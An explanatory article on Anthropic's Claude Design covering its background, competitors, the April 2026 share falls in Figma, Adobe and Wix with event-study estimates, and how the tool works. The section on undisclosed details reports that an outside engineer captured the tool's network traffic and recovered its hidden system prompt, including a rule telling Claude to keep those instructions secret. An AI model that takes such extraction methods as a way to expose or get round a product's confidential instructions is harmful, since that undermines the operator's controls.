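# Claude Design: Anthropic's tool for prototypes, slides and marketing material

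## Design software and AI-written interfaces before April 2026

Claude Design is a tool from the AI company Anthropic for making app screens, websites, slide decks and marketing pages. The user types a description, and Anthropic's language model, Claude, builds an editable version. Anthropic launched the tool for paying subscribers on 17 April 2026 as a research preview, an early public release still in testing. The company rebuilt it that June and later merged it into the main Claude product. The separate site is due to close on 14 December 2026.

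By April 2026, Google had already offered a tool similar to Claude Design for nearly eleven months, and the design company Figma had one too. Software shares had been falling since October 2025.

### From sketch to working screen

Designers usually work from rough to finished. They start with a wireframe, a plain sketch that uses boxes and lines to mark where the menu, the photograph and the checkout button will go. They then make a mock-up, which adds the real fonts, colours and pictures and looks like the finished screen. Next they make a prototype, a set of linked screens that people can click through, so the team can find problems, such as a basket icon that nobody notices, before engineers spend time building the screens. In the last step, the handoff, the designer passes the files and instructions to engineers, who rebuild everything in code. Slide decks don't need a handoff because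 the designer's file is the finished product.

Figma complains in its *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report it files with US regulators, that the traditional handoff from designers to developers relies on a written specification, which goes out of date as the designers keep changing the design.

A company with two hundred screens also has to keep them consistent. It does this with a design system, an agreed set of colours, fonts, spacing rules and reusable parts called components, such as buttons, menus and date pickers. When a designer changes a component, the change can carry through to every screen that uses it. An AI tool that uses a different shade of blue on each new page is therefore not much use to a large company, however good the page looks.

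### What the four companies sell

Figma sells browser software in which several people can work on the same design at once. Its customers range from freelancers to product teams at Fortune 500 companies, and they pay per user. About two-thirds of its monthly users in late 2025 were not designers. Adobe is older and sells a much wider range of software. Its *Form 10-K* covers Photoshop for images, Illustrator for graphics and Premiere Pro for video, all aimed at creative professionals. It also covers Acrobat and the simpler Express, for office workers and consumers, and a large line of marketing software for businesses. Wix lets people without technical training build and run websites. Wix (2026) reported revenue of $524 million for the last quarter of 2025, up 14% from a year earlier. Canva, which is privately held, sells easy, template-based design software, mostly to people who aren't designers.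 Gordon (2026), in *Canva debuts a new suite of agentic tools*, reported that Canva had 265 million users and plans ranging from free to $100 a month.

These businesses overlap with Claude Design to very different degrees. Clickable prototypes are central to Figma's business, landing pages are close to Wix's, and people often use Canva for quick decks. Adobe looks the least exposed of the four, at least on product grounds, because retouching photographs and editing films don't involve writing web pages, though Adobe Express is more exposed.

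### Why a language model can design

A language model can write a web page because web pages are made of text. HTML lists what is on the page, CSS sets how it looks, and JavaScript controls what happens when somebody clicks. The browser reads all three and draws the page. A slide can be made the same way, as a web page with fixed proportions.

Take a green button with rounded corners and white lettering that reads "Add to basket", and that changes to "Added" when a shopper clicks it. In code:

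```html
<style>
  .buy { background: green; color: white; padding: 12px 24px; border-radius: 8px; }
</style>
<button class="buy" onclick="this.textContent = 'Added'">Add to basket</button>
```

The second line styles the button. It sets the colours, how rounded the corners are, and the space around the words, which is 12 pixels above and below and 24 on either side. The last line creates the button, applies that styling under the name "buy", and changes the label when someone clicks.

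An image generator asked for the same button returns a grid of coloured dots, 9,600 of them at 200 by 48 pixels, with nothing to mark them as a button. A shopper can't click it, changing the wording means repainting it, and an engineer still has to build the real one. Adobe's Firefly models can also produce vector graphics, which store shapes instead of dots, but a vector drawing of a button still isn't a working one. In the code version, replacing "green" with "navy" recolours every button on the page named "buy", so "buy" works as a small component. Stephen Toback of Duke University described this gap in *Google & Stitch* (2026), complaining that earlier AI tools could give interface designers a pretty image or a clever headline but didn't understand how the parts of a user's experience connect.

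When a model designs by writing code, there is no image until a browser renders it. Valid code can still make a long label spill out of its box or put a heading on top of a photograph, and checking for these errors requires some way of looking at the rendered result.

### The tools that already existed

Since 2024, Claude had been able to put a document, web page or small app into an artifact, a separate item beside the conversation that the user can open and try. Keegan noted in *Anthropic launches “Claude Design,” sending shares of Figma and Adobe down*, on the day Claude Design launched, that Claude could make designs and user interfaces before there was a dedicated app for them.

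Google introduced Stitch on 20 May 2025 as an experiment that turns a written prompt or an image, such as a napkin sketch, into interface designs and the code for them (Nallatamby, Benard and El-Husseini, 2025, *From idea to app*). Neowin's *Google debuts AI tool for generating UI designs from prompts* reported that users could export the code or paste the design into Figma for further work. It also mentioned v0, from the web company Vercel, as an earlier tool of the kind.

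On 18 March 2026, Banks (2026), in *Introducing “vibe design” with Stitch*, announced that Google had rebuilt Stitch around a canvas, an open work area where people create and revise designs in plain language. The Decoder's *Google Labs turns Stitch into a full AI design platform* describes an agent that could pursue several ideas at once, voice control, and a file called DESIGN.md for carrying design rules from one tool to another. The new version was also free. The Next Web's *Figma’s numbers say AI is a tailwind* (2026) attributes an 8.8% one-day fall in Figma's shares to the upgrade. That may well be right, but Figma began enforcing limits on its customers' use of AI features the day Google announced the rebuild, which may also have contributed to the fall.

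Figma had launched its own version, Figma Make, in the second quarter of 2025. It turns a prompt directly into a working prototype, skipping the wireframe and mock-up. The user can then refine the result by writing more prompts, editing the code or moving things by hand. Customers can bring in their existing design systems. For most of the AI behind such features, Figma relies on other companies' models, which its annual report calls "off-the-shelf". Before Figma and Anthropic became rivals, Figma also had an app inside Claude and a server that lets AI coding agents read Figma designs directly. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard developed at Anthropic.

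Startups had meanwhile shown that people would pay for such tools. Gamma makes slide decks and small websites from prompts, and Sacra's *Canva becomes AI marketing operating system* puts Gamma's annual recurring revenue at about $102 million by October 2025. Lovable, a Swedish company, builds working web apps from a description. Base44, a similar company that Wix had bought, had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue by March 2026, about a year after its founding. Canva announced its rebuild around AI agents on 16 April 2026, one day before Anthropic launched Claude Design.

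### Anthropic Labs and Claude Opus 4.7

Claude Design came out of Labs, Anthropic's team for experimental products. In *Introducing Labs* (January 2026), Anthropic announced that it was expanding the team and that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and until then Anthropic's chief product officer, would join Ben Mann there. Labs releases unpolished products, sees what early users do with them, and scales up whatever works. Anthropic's best example is Claude Code, its agent for writing software, which by the company's account went from research preview to billion-dollar product in six months. Most experiments presumably don't grow like that, but Claude Code's success gave competitors a reason to take a Labs preview seriously.

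Claude Design ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had a stronger model it had not released. The important change for design work was that Opus 4.7 could accept larger images. Anthropic gives the limit as 2,576 pixels on the longer side, or about 3.75 megapixels, more than three times what earlier Claude models could accept.

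A full-HD screenshot, 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, is about 2.1 megapixels. "More than three times" implies a limit of roughly 1.25 megapixels for the older models, so the screenshot had to be shrunk to about 1,490 pixels wide. Lettering 12 pixels high shrank to about 9, and hairline borders blurred into their surroundings. Opus 4.7 can process the same screenshot at full size. That should help it copy a mock-up's spacing accurately. It should also help with the weakness described above, because a model given a screenshot of its own page has a better chance of detecting a label that has spilled out of its box. Screenshots from very sharp displays still exceed the limit, since one of 2,880 by 1,800 pixels is over 5 megapixels.

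Anthropic, which sells the model, also described it as "more tasteful and creative" and better at interfaces and slides. More usefully, it warned that Opus 4.7 follows instructions literally where older models read them loosely or skipped parts, so old prompts can give unexpected results. This helps designers with a precise brief but may not help people who give vague instructions.

### The software sell-off

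By April 2026, investors had spent months selling software shares for fear that AI laboratories would take software companies' customers. Much of the worry concerned pricing, because companies like Figma charge by the seat. If AI lets five people do the work of ten, the customer cancels five seats, and if staff can build a replacement by describing it to a model (vibe coding), the customer might cancel all ten. Axios' *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026) quotes Billy Fitzsimmons, a Piper Sandler analyst who thought these two concerns could limit what investors would pay for software companies.

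The steepest drop came after Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, on Friday 30 January. The plug-ins automated tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The next Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which has a large legal business, fell a record 16%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026). By that Thursday the S&P 500's software and services index had lost about $1 trillion in market value since 28 January, Singh and Ahmed reported. The S&P 500 itself had set a record that same week, so this was not a general crash. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. software stocks tumble sparks concerns that AI trade is reshaping markets* (2026) reported that the sector had trailed the wider market by nearly 24 percentage points over three months, close to the worst gap in three decades of data.

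Many professionals thought this was overdone. Mark Murphy of J.P. Morgan called it an "illogical leap" from office plug-ins to companies writing their own replacements for all the software they use. Paul Wick of Seligman Investments told S&P Global (Struta, 2026) that he saw no real sign of corporations replacing their big suppliers with in-house software. Wick also gave explanations that did not depend on AI products: many software companies had matured and were growing more slowly, and layoffs at large customers were already reducing the number of seats.

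Software stocks slumped a second time on 9 April, days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a stronger model it was holding back over cybersecurity concerns. Reuters' *US software stocks slump on renewed AI disruption jitters* (2026) lists Adobe among the stocks that fell that day, and also mentions a shaky ceasefire between the US and Iran and trouble in private credit. Bloomberg's *Software Slumps Anew With Growth Hopes ‘Dashed on the Rocks’* (2026) reports that the main software fund closed at its lowest level since November 2023.

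| Date in 2026 | Measure | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | iShares software fund (IGV) | over 14% in six sessions, after 15% in January | Axios |
| 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | 26% since its October peak | Reuters |
| 6 February | S&P North American software index | over 20% since the start of the year | Struta |
| 9 April | S&P 500 software and services index | 25.5% since the start of the year | Reuters |
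| 9 April | iShares software fund (IGV) | over 27% since the start of the year | Bloomberg |
| 9 April | Index of software-as-a-service shares | almost 40% since the start of the year | Bloomberg |

The 26% figure from February and the 25.5% figure from April measure falls from different starting points. The April figure excludes whatever the index lost between October and the new year, so the index had probably fallen further by April.

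Gordon reported on 16 April that shares in the design companies Adobe and Figma had fallen, Adobe's by more than 30% in twelve months and Figma's by almost 85% since its stock-market debut in July 2025. Figma sold its shares at $33, and they peaked at $142.92 soon after the debut, according to The Next Web. The 85% must be measured from the high prices of early trading, because a fall that large from $33 would have left the shares at about $5, and their low for the year, as of May 2026, was $16.60. Somebody who had bought at the offer price was down by about half at worst.

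## The reported plan and the fall in Adobe, Figma and Wix shares, 14 to 17 April 2026

Design company shares were already volatile when news of Claude Design emerged. Figma's shares fell about 5% on each of 8, 9 and 10 April, around the time of the second software slump, then rose 5.6% on Monday 13 April to close at $19.17, according to Twelve Data's *Historical data* (2026). The same day, the broker BTIG began covering Adobe and Figma with neutral ratings. It wanted a clearer idea of how AI would change creative work before recommending Adobe's shares.

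### Tuesday's report

On Tuesday 14 April The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.7 and a new tool for designing websites and presentations, and that both could come out that week. The reporter, Stephanie Palazzolo, cited one person familiar with the matter. Ashraf (2026) wrote in *ADBE, WIX, FIG, GDDY Stocks Fall As Anthropic Reportedly Prepares To Launch* that people with or without technical skills would describe a presentation, website, landing page or product in ordinary language, and the tool would make it. Hwang reported for the Korean outlet DigitalToday that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment. VibeCodeHQ, a site about AI coding, noted that Anthropic had published nothing about the tool's price or whether it would be a separate product.

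Design shares fell that same day as investors sold on the word of one anonymous source, three days before Claude Design launched on 17 April. Anthropic's recent growth may help explain why investors took the story seriously. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 and AI design tool* put the company's annualised revenue at $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025.

Reports differ on how far the shares fell. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Adobe, Wix and Figma each fell more than 2%. AllMind's *Figma and Wix shares tumble as Anthropic targets AI web design market* gives falls of 6% for Figma, 4.7% for Wix, 2.7% for Adobe and 3% for GoDaddy, which sells domain names and a website builder. Ashraf, whose article appeared eleven minutes before the market closed, reported that all four were down between 2% and 3%.

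These figures can all be right, because prices kept moving through the afternoon. Adobe closed at $235.66, down 1.85% (ChartExchange, 2026), so its reported fall of "more than two percent" was true for part of the day but not at the close.

The size of Figma's fall on Tuesday also depends on the starting price. The shares fell 4.0% from Monday's close of $19.17 to Tuesday's close of $18.41, which is how investors normally measure a day's change. They fell 6.3% from Tuesday's opening price of $19.65, and Twelve Data's "% Change" column uses this 6.3% figure. AllMind's 6% may come from the same calculation, or from a price in the middle of the session, when Figma traded as low as $17.65. The closing falls for Wix and GoDaddy may also have been smaller than the ones AllMind gives.

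Amateur traders on the message board Stocktwits disagreed about what the news meant. Ashraf quotes one who thought Claude would put Adobe and Figma "out of business" and mentions another who saw a chance to buy. The shares then rose for at least a day.

### Krieger's resignation and Wednesday's rebound

On Tuesday evening Figma disclosed that Mike Krieger, Anthropic's former chief product officer, had resigned from its board. Until three days before the launch, he was both a Figma director and a member of Labs, the Anthropic team that was about to release a competing product.

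In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the form US companies use to announce important events, Figma stated that Krieger had told it on 14 April that he was leaving immediately. Figma also stated that he had no disagreement with the company over its "operations, policies, or practices". The filing mentions neither Anthropic nor the design tool. Stock Unlock logs it at 6:10 pm, two hours after regular trading ended, so Wednesday was the first full session in which investors could react to it. Some records date the filing 15 April because the regulator dates anything received after 5:30 pm to the next business day.

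Martin Peers of The Information called Krieger's departure Figma's "Apple moment". In 2009 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, left Apple's board eleven months after the first Android phone appeared and a month after Google introduced its Chrome operating system. Krieger, by contrast, left before Anthropic had announced its rival product. But Labs had presumably been working on the tool for some time, and the filing doesn't cover how Figma handled the conflict of interest.

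Figma's shares rose 10.4% on Wednesday to $20.33, well above their price before the report, even though the resignation seemed bad for Figma because it made Palazzolo's report more believable. Yahoo Finance's *This Propelled Figma’s (FIG) Double-Digit Gain Today* (2026) attributed the rise mainly to optimism across the market and renewed confidence in AI-related shares. That can't be the whole explanation, because the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, rose only 0.8% that day.

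The release of Opus 4.7 on Thursday 16 April confirmed half of Palazzolo's report. Rallies' *Figma stock climbs as SEC filing details board resignation* (2026) reported that Figma rose about 3.2% during the day and linked the rise to the Krieger filing. In *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 4.7 for high-quality interfaces; Adobe, Figma shares fall*, Agarwal (2026) reported that Figma fell and linked the fall to the model's release. Neither move lasted, and Figma closed at $20.32, one cent lower than on Wednesday.

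### Launch day

Figma's shares rose as much as 5.6% on Friday 17 April and Adobe's as much as 2.4% before falling. By the time Reuters published *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026), Figma was down 6.4% at $19.03 and Adobe was down 0.7% at $246.49. Both fell further before the close, ending the day down 6.9% for Figma and 1.5% for Adobe, according to TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026).

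The price record matches the reported fall in Figma shares. They closed at $18.90 on Friday, 6.99% below Thursday's close, so TechCentral.ie seems to have dropped the last digit instead of rounding up to 7.0%. Twelve Data's own column shows a fall of 10.09%, again because it measures from the opening price, $21.02. Twelve Data appears to count only part of the market, but by its count more than twice as many Figma shares were traded on Friday as on Thursday, and more than on any other day between 6 April and 6 May.

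Reuters, TechCentral.ie and Keegan reported launch-day falls in Figma and Adobe shares but left out Wix. EODHD's *Wix.Com Ltd (WIX NASDAQ) stock market data APIs* (2026) lists Wix at about $65.30 on Monday 13 April, before anyone had reported the tool. It closed at $68.24 on launch day, Friday 17 April, according to AlphaQuery's *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX)* (2026). That is about 4.5% higher, though the two prices don't show whether Wix rose or fell on the Friday.

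### Taking out the market's own movement

A share can fall because of news about the company or because most shares fell that day. Economists separate the two with an event study, which compares a share's price change on the day of the news with the change that would probably have occurred without the news.

The comparison depends on a number called beta, which measures how far a share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, and to fall 1.5% when the market falls 1%. Formally, beta is the covariance of the share's returns with the market's returns, divided by the variance of the market's returns. Researchers usually estimate it from months of trading before the event, so that the event itself can't distort it. What remains after subtracting the market's expected effect is the abnormal return:

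abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

Fuller versions also subtract a small constant for the share's own average drift, which makes little difference over a single day.

The market rose on both days that Figma fell. AM 590 The Answer's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/14/2026* (2026) credits the gain on 14 April to hopes of new talks between the US and Iran. On 17 April, Iran said the Strait of Hormuz was open again to oil tankers, and oil prices fell 9%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 4/17/2026* (2026). Figma's percentage falls therefore understate how badly it did compared with the market.

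Figma has no reliable beta. It had been on the stock market for less than nine months, and Stock Analysis' *Figma, Inc. (FIG)* (2026) marks its beta as not available. M1, an investing platform, gives −3.8, which would mean that Figma tends to rise 3.8% when the market falls 1%. That figure isn't believable and probably reflects the months in which Figma's shares fell sharply while the market rose. Adobe's beta is 1.42 according to Google Finance, and Wix's is 1.26 according to Twelve Data. A beta of 1.5 is a reasonable guess for a younger and more volatile company in the same business, and trying 1 and 2 as well shows how much the result depends on that guess.

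On 14 April the S&P 500 rose from 6,886.24 to 6,967.38, or 1.18%. With a beta of 1.5, Figma should have risen 1.5 × 1.18 = 1.77%. It fell 3.96%, so its abnormal return was −3.96 − 1.77, or about −5.7%. On 17 April the index rose from 7,041.28 to 7,126.06, or 1.20%, so Figma should have risen 1.8%. It fell 6.99%, so its abnormal return was about −8.8%. The index figures for 15 and 16 April come from WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 4/16/2026* (2026).

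| Date | Main news | Figma's close | Change from previous close | S&P 500 | Abnormal return, beta 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 April | The Information's report | $18.41 | −4.0% | +1.2% | −5.7% |
| 15 April | First session after Krieger's resignation | $20.33 | +10.4% | +0.8% | +9.2% |
| 16 April | Release of Opus 4.7 | $20.32 | 0.0% | +0.3% | −0.4% |
| 17 April | Launch of Claude Design | $18.90 | −7.0% | +1.2% | −8.8% |

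The guess about beta makes little difference. The abnormal returns on the two days of falls are −5.1% and −8.2% with a beta of 1, and −6.3% and −9.4% with a beta of 2.

Stock Analysis counted about 522 million Figma shares in early March, and the market value on Google Finance on 30 April implies about 527 million. At 525 million shares, the 76-cent fall on 14 April took about $400 million off Figma's market value, Wednesday's rise added about $1 billion, and the $1.42 fall on launch day took off about $750 million. The abnormal losses on the two days of falls, measured against the value expected from the market's movement, were roughly $580 million and $940 million.

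Adobe's percentage losses were small, but it is a far bigger company. Based on the 404 million shares that Google Finance listed in June, its fall of $4.45 a share on 14 April cut its market value by about $1.8 billion, more than four times Figma's loss that day.

An abnormal return also has to be large compared with the share's usual movements. AlphaQuery's *Figma, Inc. (FIG)* (2026) puts Figma's volatility over the 20 trading days to 6 April at about 74% a year. Dividing by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year, gives a standard deviation of about 4.6% a day. The abnormal return on 14 April was 1.2 standard deviations, which was quite common for Figma even without special news. The abnormal return on launch day was 1.9, just short of the roughly 2 that researchers conventionally require before they rule out chance. Wednesday's rise, at 2.0, was the most unusual movement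 of the week.

### Whether the tool caused the falls

The best evidence that Claude Design moved these shares is their reversal on Friday, the day it launched. Figma and Adobe were both rising in a rising market before Anthropic's announcement, and both were falling after it. Given its beta of 1.42, Adobe's abnormal return that day was about −3.2%. The cause seems to have been specific to design companies, and no other news that day fits nearly as well. Figma also rose on 14 April, to as much as 5.6% above the previous close, but daily records don't show when it peaked, so the peak may have come before or after the report.

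The relative sizes of the falls also give some support to the design tool as the explanation. By AllMind's figures, Figma fell most on 14 April and Adobe least, which matches how closely each company's products resemble the tool Palazzolo described. But Figma's shares swing further than Adobe's on almost any news, and reporters picked these four companies because they suited the story. A fairer test would have used a list chosen beforehand that included software companies unrelated to design. If a payroll software company had also lost 5% that afternoon, the design tool would be a poor explanation for Figma's loss.

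For the same reason, an index of software shares would be a better benchmark than the S&P 500, since software had been moving separately from the rest of the market for months. The Nasdaq composite is a slight improvement because it has more technology companies. It rose 2.0% on 14 April and 1.5% on 17 April, which makes Figma's abnormal falls slightly larger, at 5.9% and 8.5% with a beta of 1. The Nasdaq's gains are evidence against a general retreat from technology shares, but software shares in particular may still have done badly on those days.

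Other AI news makes Tuesday's falls harder to attribute to the design tool than Friday's. Palazzolo reported a new model as well as the tool, and a model that writes better code could worry investors in any software company. Opus 4.7 came out on Thursday without the tool, and Figma closed almost unchanged, even though Canva also announced its rebuild that day. This suggests that the tool worried investors more than the model did, though they had known since Tuesday that the model was coming and may have already reacted to it.

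Figma's shares rose 10% on Wednesday, although Anthropic had not denied the report and its executive had just left Figma's board. That rise is hard to explain if investors had decided on Tuesday that Anthropic would take Figma's customers. Some may have treated the report as a rumour, or decided that Tuesday's sellers had overreacted. Tuesday's fall was within Figma's normal range and lasted one day, so by itself it is weak evidence that investors saw Anthropic as a threat to Figma.

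The rebound helps explain why the shares could still fall on Friday. If investors had fully believed the report and guessed the product's quality correctly, they would have learned nothing new from the launch, and the shares should hardly have moved. On Friday they learned that the tool was real, what it could do and who could use it. Figma's 8.8% fall therefore measures how much worse the launch was for the company than investors had expected that morning, not the total harm they thought Claude Design would do or the number of customers Figma would actually lose.

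The dates don't support the claim for Wix, because most of its fall that month came before the public heard of Claude Design. AllMind's *Why Wix.com Stock Plummeted in April* connects a fall of more than 17% over the month to the tool's launch. It also mentions that Wix spent more than $1.6 billion buying back its own shares, and that the banks UBS and Citizens both downgraded the stock. But according to Twelve Data, Wix traded at $84.25 on 6 April and was down to about $65.30 by 13 April, a loss of 22% in the week before The Information reported the plan. The shares then rose over the four days that ended with the launch.

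The evidence also covers only two days and a handful of companies. Event studies are most convincing when they average over dozens or hundreds of similar announcements, so that unrelated news cancels out. Many of the same funds buy and sell these companies' shares together, so a fall in Adobe is not fully independent confirmation of a fall in Figma. The result depends heavily on the days chosen. From Monday's close to Friday's, which covers the report, the resignation and the launch, Figma lost 1.4%, or about $140 million, while the S&P 500 gained 3.5%.

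## What Anthropic launched on 17 April 2026 and how it worked

Claude Design began as a side project. In autumn 2025 Nate Parrott was the only product designer on a small Anthropic team whose engineers were finishing features faster than he could design them. In *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it to explore*, Parrott (2026) recalls that he first gave Claude text and screenshots and asked for a design, but the results were poor. He did better when he had Claude write web pages, and he built a screen with the chat on the left and the page on the right. Other designers at Anthropic started using it. Labs assigned staff to the project after an offsite where everyone used it to make slides, often while waiting for their turn to present.

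The version that Anthropic launched in April had the same basic arrangement, a conversation beside a canvas where the design appears.

### Access and price

Anthropic released Claude Design gradually through the day to subscribers on its Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans. It was off by default on the Enterprise plan, so staff had to wait for an administrator to enable it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain why, but one reason may be that the tool didn't yet support audit logs, the records of who did what that large companies often need for security reviews. *Claude Design subscription usage and pricing*, an Anthropic help page from about two weeks later, mentions this limitation.

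The subscription covered the tool up to a usage limit, after which subscribers could pay for extra usage. Anthropic's announcement suggests that design work shared this limit with the rest of Claude, but Glennon's *Claude Just Got a Visual Side* told Syracuse University staff that it had a separate one.

Some Enterprise customers pay by usage instead of per seat, and Anthropic charged them its standard developer rates. VentureBeat's *Anthropic just launched Claude Design* (2026) lists these as $5 per million tokens that Claude reads and $25 per million that it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. By May, Anthropic was also giving each of these users a one-time credit worth about 20 typical prompts.

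Anthropic set no date for a finished release. It told VentureBeat that this was deliberate and that it would use user feedback to decide when the tool was ready.

### Starting a project

A user started by typing a description into a chat box in a sidebar headed "Let's prototype", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Design to speed up graphic design projects* (2026). The user could also upload Word documents, PowerPoint decks, Excel workbooks and images, such as a photograph of a paper sketch. In SiliconANGLE's example, a marketer uploads a description of a new smart home appliance and asks for a banner ad.

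To help a design look like an existing product, a user could also point Claude at the code for a company's software or use a web capture tool to copy elements from the company's live website. Claude could automatically apply a team's design system to each new project.

Anthropic told VentureBeat that when a user linked a local codebase, the company did not upload or store it, or train models on it. But Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so any code Claude reads must at least pass through them. A company with strict rules about where its code goes would need more detail than this statement provides.

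Claude often asked questions before designing anything. The best evidence is *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, by Valiukas, an engineer outside Anthropic. He saved the data passing between his browser and Anthropic while the tool built him a website, and found Anthropic's standing instructions to Claude, including one to ask at least ten questions through an on-screen form. Valiukas had supplied about 350 words on a fictional company offering surf retreats, with nothing about colours, fonts or page structure. Claude produced a six-page site. His findings come from one session, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

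### Four ways to change the design

The first version appeared on the canvas, and the user could change it in four ways.

The simplest way to revise a design was to keep talking to Claude. Conversation suits changes to the whole design, such as a darker colour scheme or a new settings panel, and it lets the user explain the reason for a change. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Design*, a guide to the current version, recommends giving measurements where possible. "Tighten the spacing between form fields to 8px" is a clearer instruction than saying that the form looks wrong.

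The user could also click on an element and attach a comment to it, which showed which element they meant. Without this, "make the button bigger" would be ambiguous on a page with six buttons.

Direct edits let users change the design without asking Claude. In April, Anthropic mentioned them only for text, such as clicking on a heading and retyping it. The current version also lets people drag, resize and align elements. Parrott recommends direct edits for finishing touches because people judge size and alignment better by eye and these edits don't count towards the usage limit.

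Claude could also add sliders to a design for whatever the user wanted to adjust, such as spacing, colour or layout, whereas ordinary design software has the same controls for every project. Parrott asked for sliders and presets for an app's colours because he didn't want to describe colours in words. For an app showing subway times, his controls changed how the animation moved. SiliconANGLE describes a "Tweaks" button for requesting such controls. After adjusting one part of a design, the user could ask Claude to make the same change everywhere else.

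### Sharing and export

A user could keep a design private, let anyone in the organisation with the link view it, or let colleagues edit it. Colleagues with edit access could also join the same chat with Claude and give it instructions. Anthropic acknowledged to VentureBeat that collaboration was still basic and that the editing tools were unpolished in places.

The export formats suited different purposes:

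| Export | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|
| PDF | Read or print fixed pages |
| PPTX | Open the slides in PowerPoint |
| Standalone HTML | Open the design in a browser and click through it |
| Canva | Edit the design by dragging and dropping, with colleagues |
| Folder | Keep the project's files |

The user could also hand the finished design to Claude Code to build as software.

Share links worked only inside the organisation, so a team that wanted to test a prototype with customers would have needed the HTML file or a colleague to sit beside each customer with the design open.

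### How the design works underneath

Every design in Claude Design is one or more web pages that Claude writes in HTML. Parrott chose HTML because Claude was good at writing it and because a web page can do almost anything that a slide deck, video or PDF can. The browser displays the page on the canvas, and Claude changes the design by editing the code.

This is also how the sliders work. Suppose Claude has written a form in which the space between the fields has a name:

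```html
<style>
  :root { --gap: 24px; }
  form { display: grid; gap: var(--gap); }
</style>
```

The second line stores the value 24 pixels under the name "gap", and the third uses it as the space between the fields. A slider for spacing changes that number. If the user moves it to 16, the browser redraws the form with the fields 8 pixels closer together, which makes the form shorter but changes nothing else about it.

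Anthropic hasn't published the code behind its sliders, so this example is only a simple version of the idea. Valiukas found a similar process in his session. When the user moves a control, the editor sends the new value to the page, which updates at once. The editor then writes the value into a marked part of the design's source file. Claude doesn't have to rewrite anything, and the saved value should still be there when Claude next works on the design.

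Because the canvas runs real code, Anthropic has to keep that code away from the user's account. According to Anthropic's *Claude Design admin guide for Team and Enterprise plans*, each preview runs in a sandboxed frame, a sealed-off part of the page loaded from a separate web domain. Code in the preview can't reach the user's login or the editor around it. The guide describes the current version, but Valiukas also saw previews on a separate domain in April.

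Claude also checked its own pages in Valiukas's session. It opened each finished design and fixed any errors the browser reported. A second copy of Claude then took screenshots, inspected the page and reported problems to the first. The second copy caught one photograph that wouldn't load, which the first replaced, but it missed another on the gallery page. The finished site had 17 photographs from the free library Unsplash, and 16 of them loaded. Valiukas saw no image search in the traffic and thinks Claude remembered the web addresses of popular photographs from its training.

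### What Anthropic has not disclosed

Anthropic named the model behind Claude Design and listed the features, but did not publish Claude's standing instructions, its software tools or its method for checking designs. Most of what outsiders know about these comes from Valiukas. He counted 55 tools, mostly for routine jobs such as reading and saving files, and 30,240 characters of instructions. The instructions include one not to reveal them.

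The instructions warn Claude against habits that make AI-written pages look alike, including heavy colour gradients and overused fonts such as Inter and Roboto. They also warn against filling empty space with unnecessary content. Other instructions, including separate sets for slide decks, wireframes and animated videos, load only when a project needs them.

Valiukas concluded that Claude Design had no special model and that people could get most of the same results from Claude Code with good enough instructions. He based the first claim on the model name in the traffic, which was the ordinary Claude Opus 4.7. That makes a separate design model unlikely, though Anthropic could still have made adjustments on its side. PCWorld's *I tried Claude Design for half an hour* (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was recommended but users could choose a different Claude model, which also suggests that the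 tool didn't depend on a model built for it. Supporting the second claim would require comparing the two tools on the same tasks, and Valiukas had only the one website.

Anthropic also gave no figures for the allowances, so subscribers couldn't work out beforehand how many designs a week's allowance would cover. Its help page describes the Pro allowance as enough for "quick explorations" and recommends the most expensive Max plan for designers.

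### Who Anthropic built it for

Anthropic listed six uses for Claude Design, most of them for a particular kind of worker.

Anthropic suggested that designers use Claude Design to turn static mock-ups into realistic prototypes that people could click. In traditional design software, Parrott explains, the designer has to draw every state of every screen and connect them by hand. A menu, for example, needs one drawing for when it is closed and another for when it is open. In Claude Design, the designer supplies the mock-ups, asks Claude to make them interactive, and can then test the prototype on users without waiting for engineers to review any code.

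Product managers could make wireframes and mock-ups of a new feature, then pass them to a designer to improve or to Claude Code to build. Anthropic's *Using Claude Design for prototypes and UX* includes a sample request for every screen a customer sees when moving from a free plan to a paid one, from the first upgrade message through the payment form to the new features.

Anthropic also meant design explorations for designers, arguing that even experienced ones try only a few ideas because they rarely have time to prototype a dozen. Parrott asks Claude for ten versions, expects most of them to be bad, and then asks for new ones that combine the parts he likes. This saves time only if the user can quickly recognise the good ones, which may be harder without design training.

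Anthropic recommended Claude Design to company founders and sales account executives for making pitch decks and presentations. They could start with a rough outline and finish in PowerPoint or Canva. Glennon suggests similar uses at a university, such as a one-page course overview for the first day of class or a proposal summary for a dean.

Marketers could make landing pages, social media posts and pictures for campaigns, then ask designers to polish them. Claude Design has no image generator, which limits marketing work more than the other uses because marketers have to supply their own product photographs. Parrott calls the tool a poor fit for designing logos and recommends uploading an existing one. According to Valiukas, Anthropic told Claude not to draw anything much more complicated than a circle or a square, and to put a striped placeholder where a picture should go.

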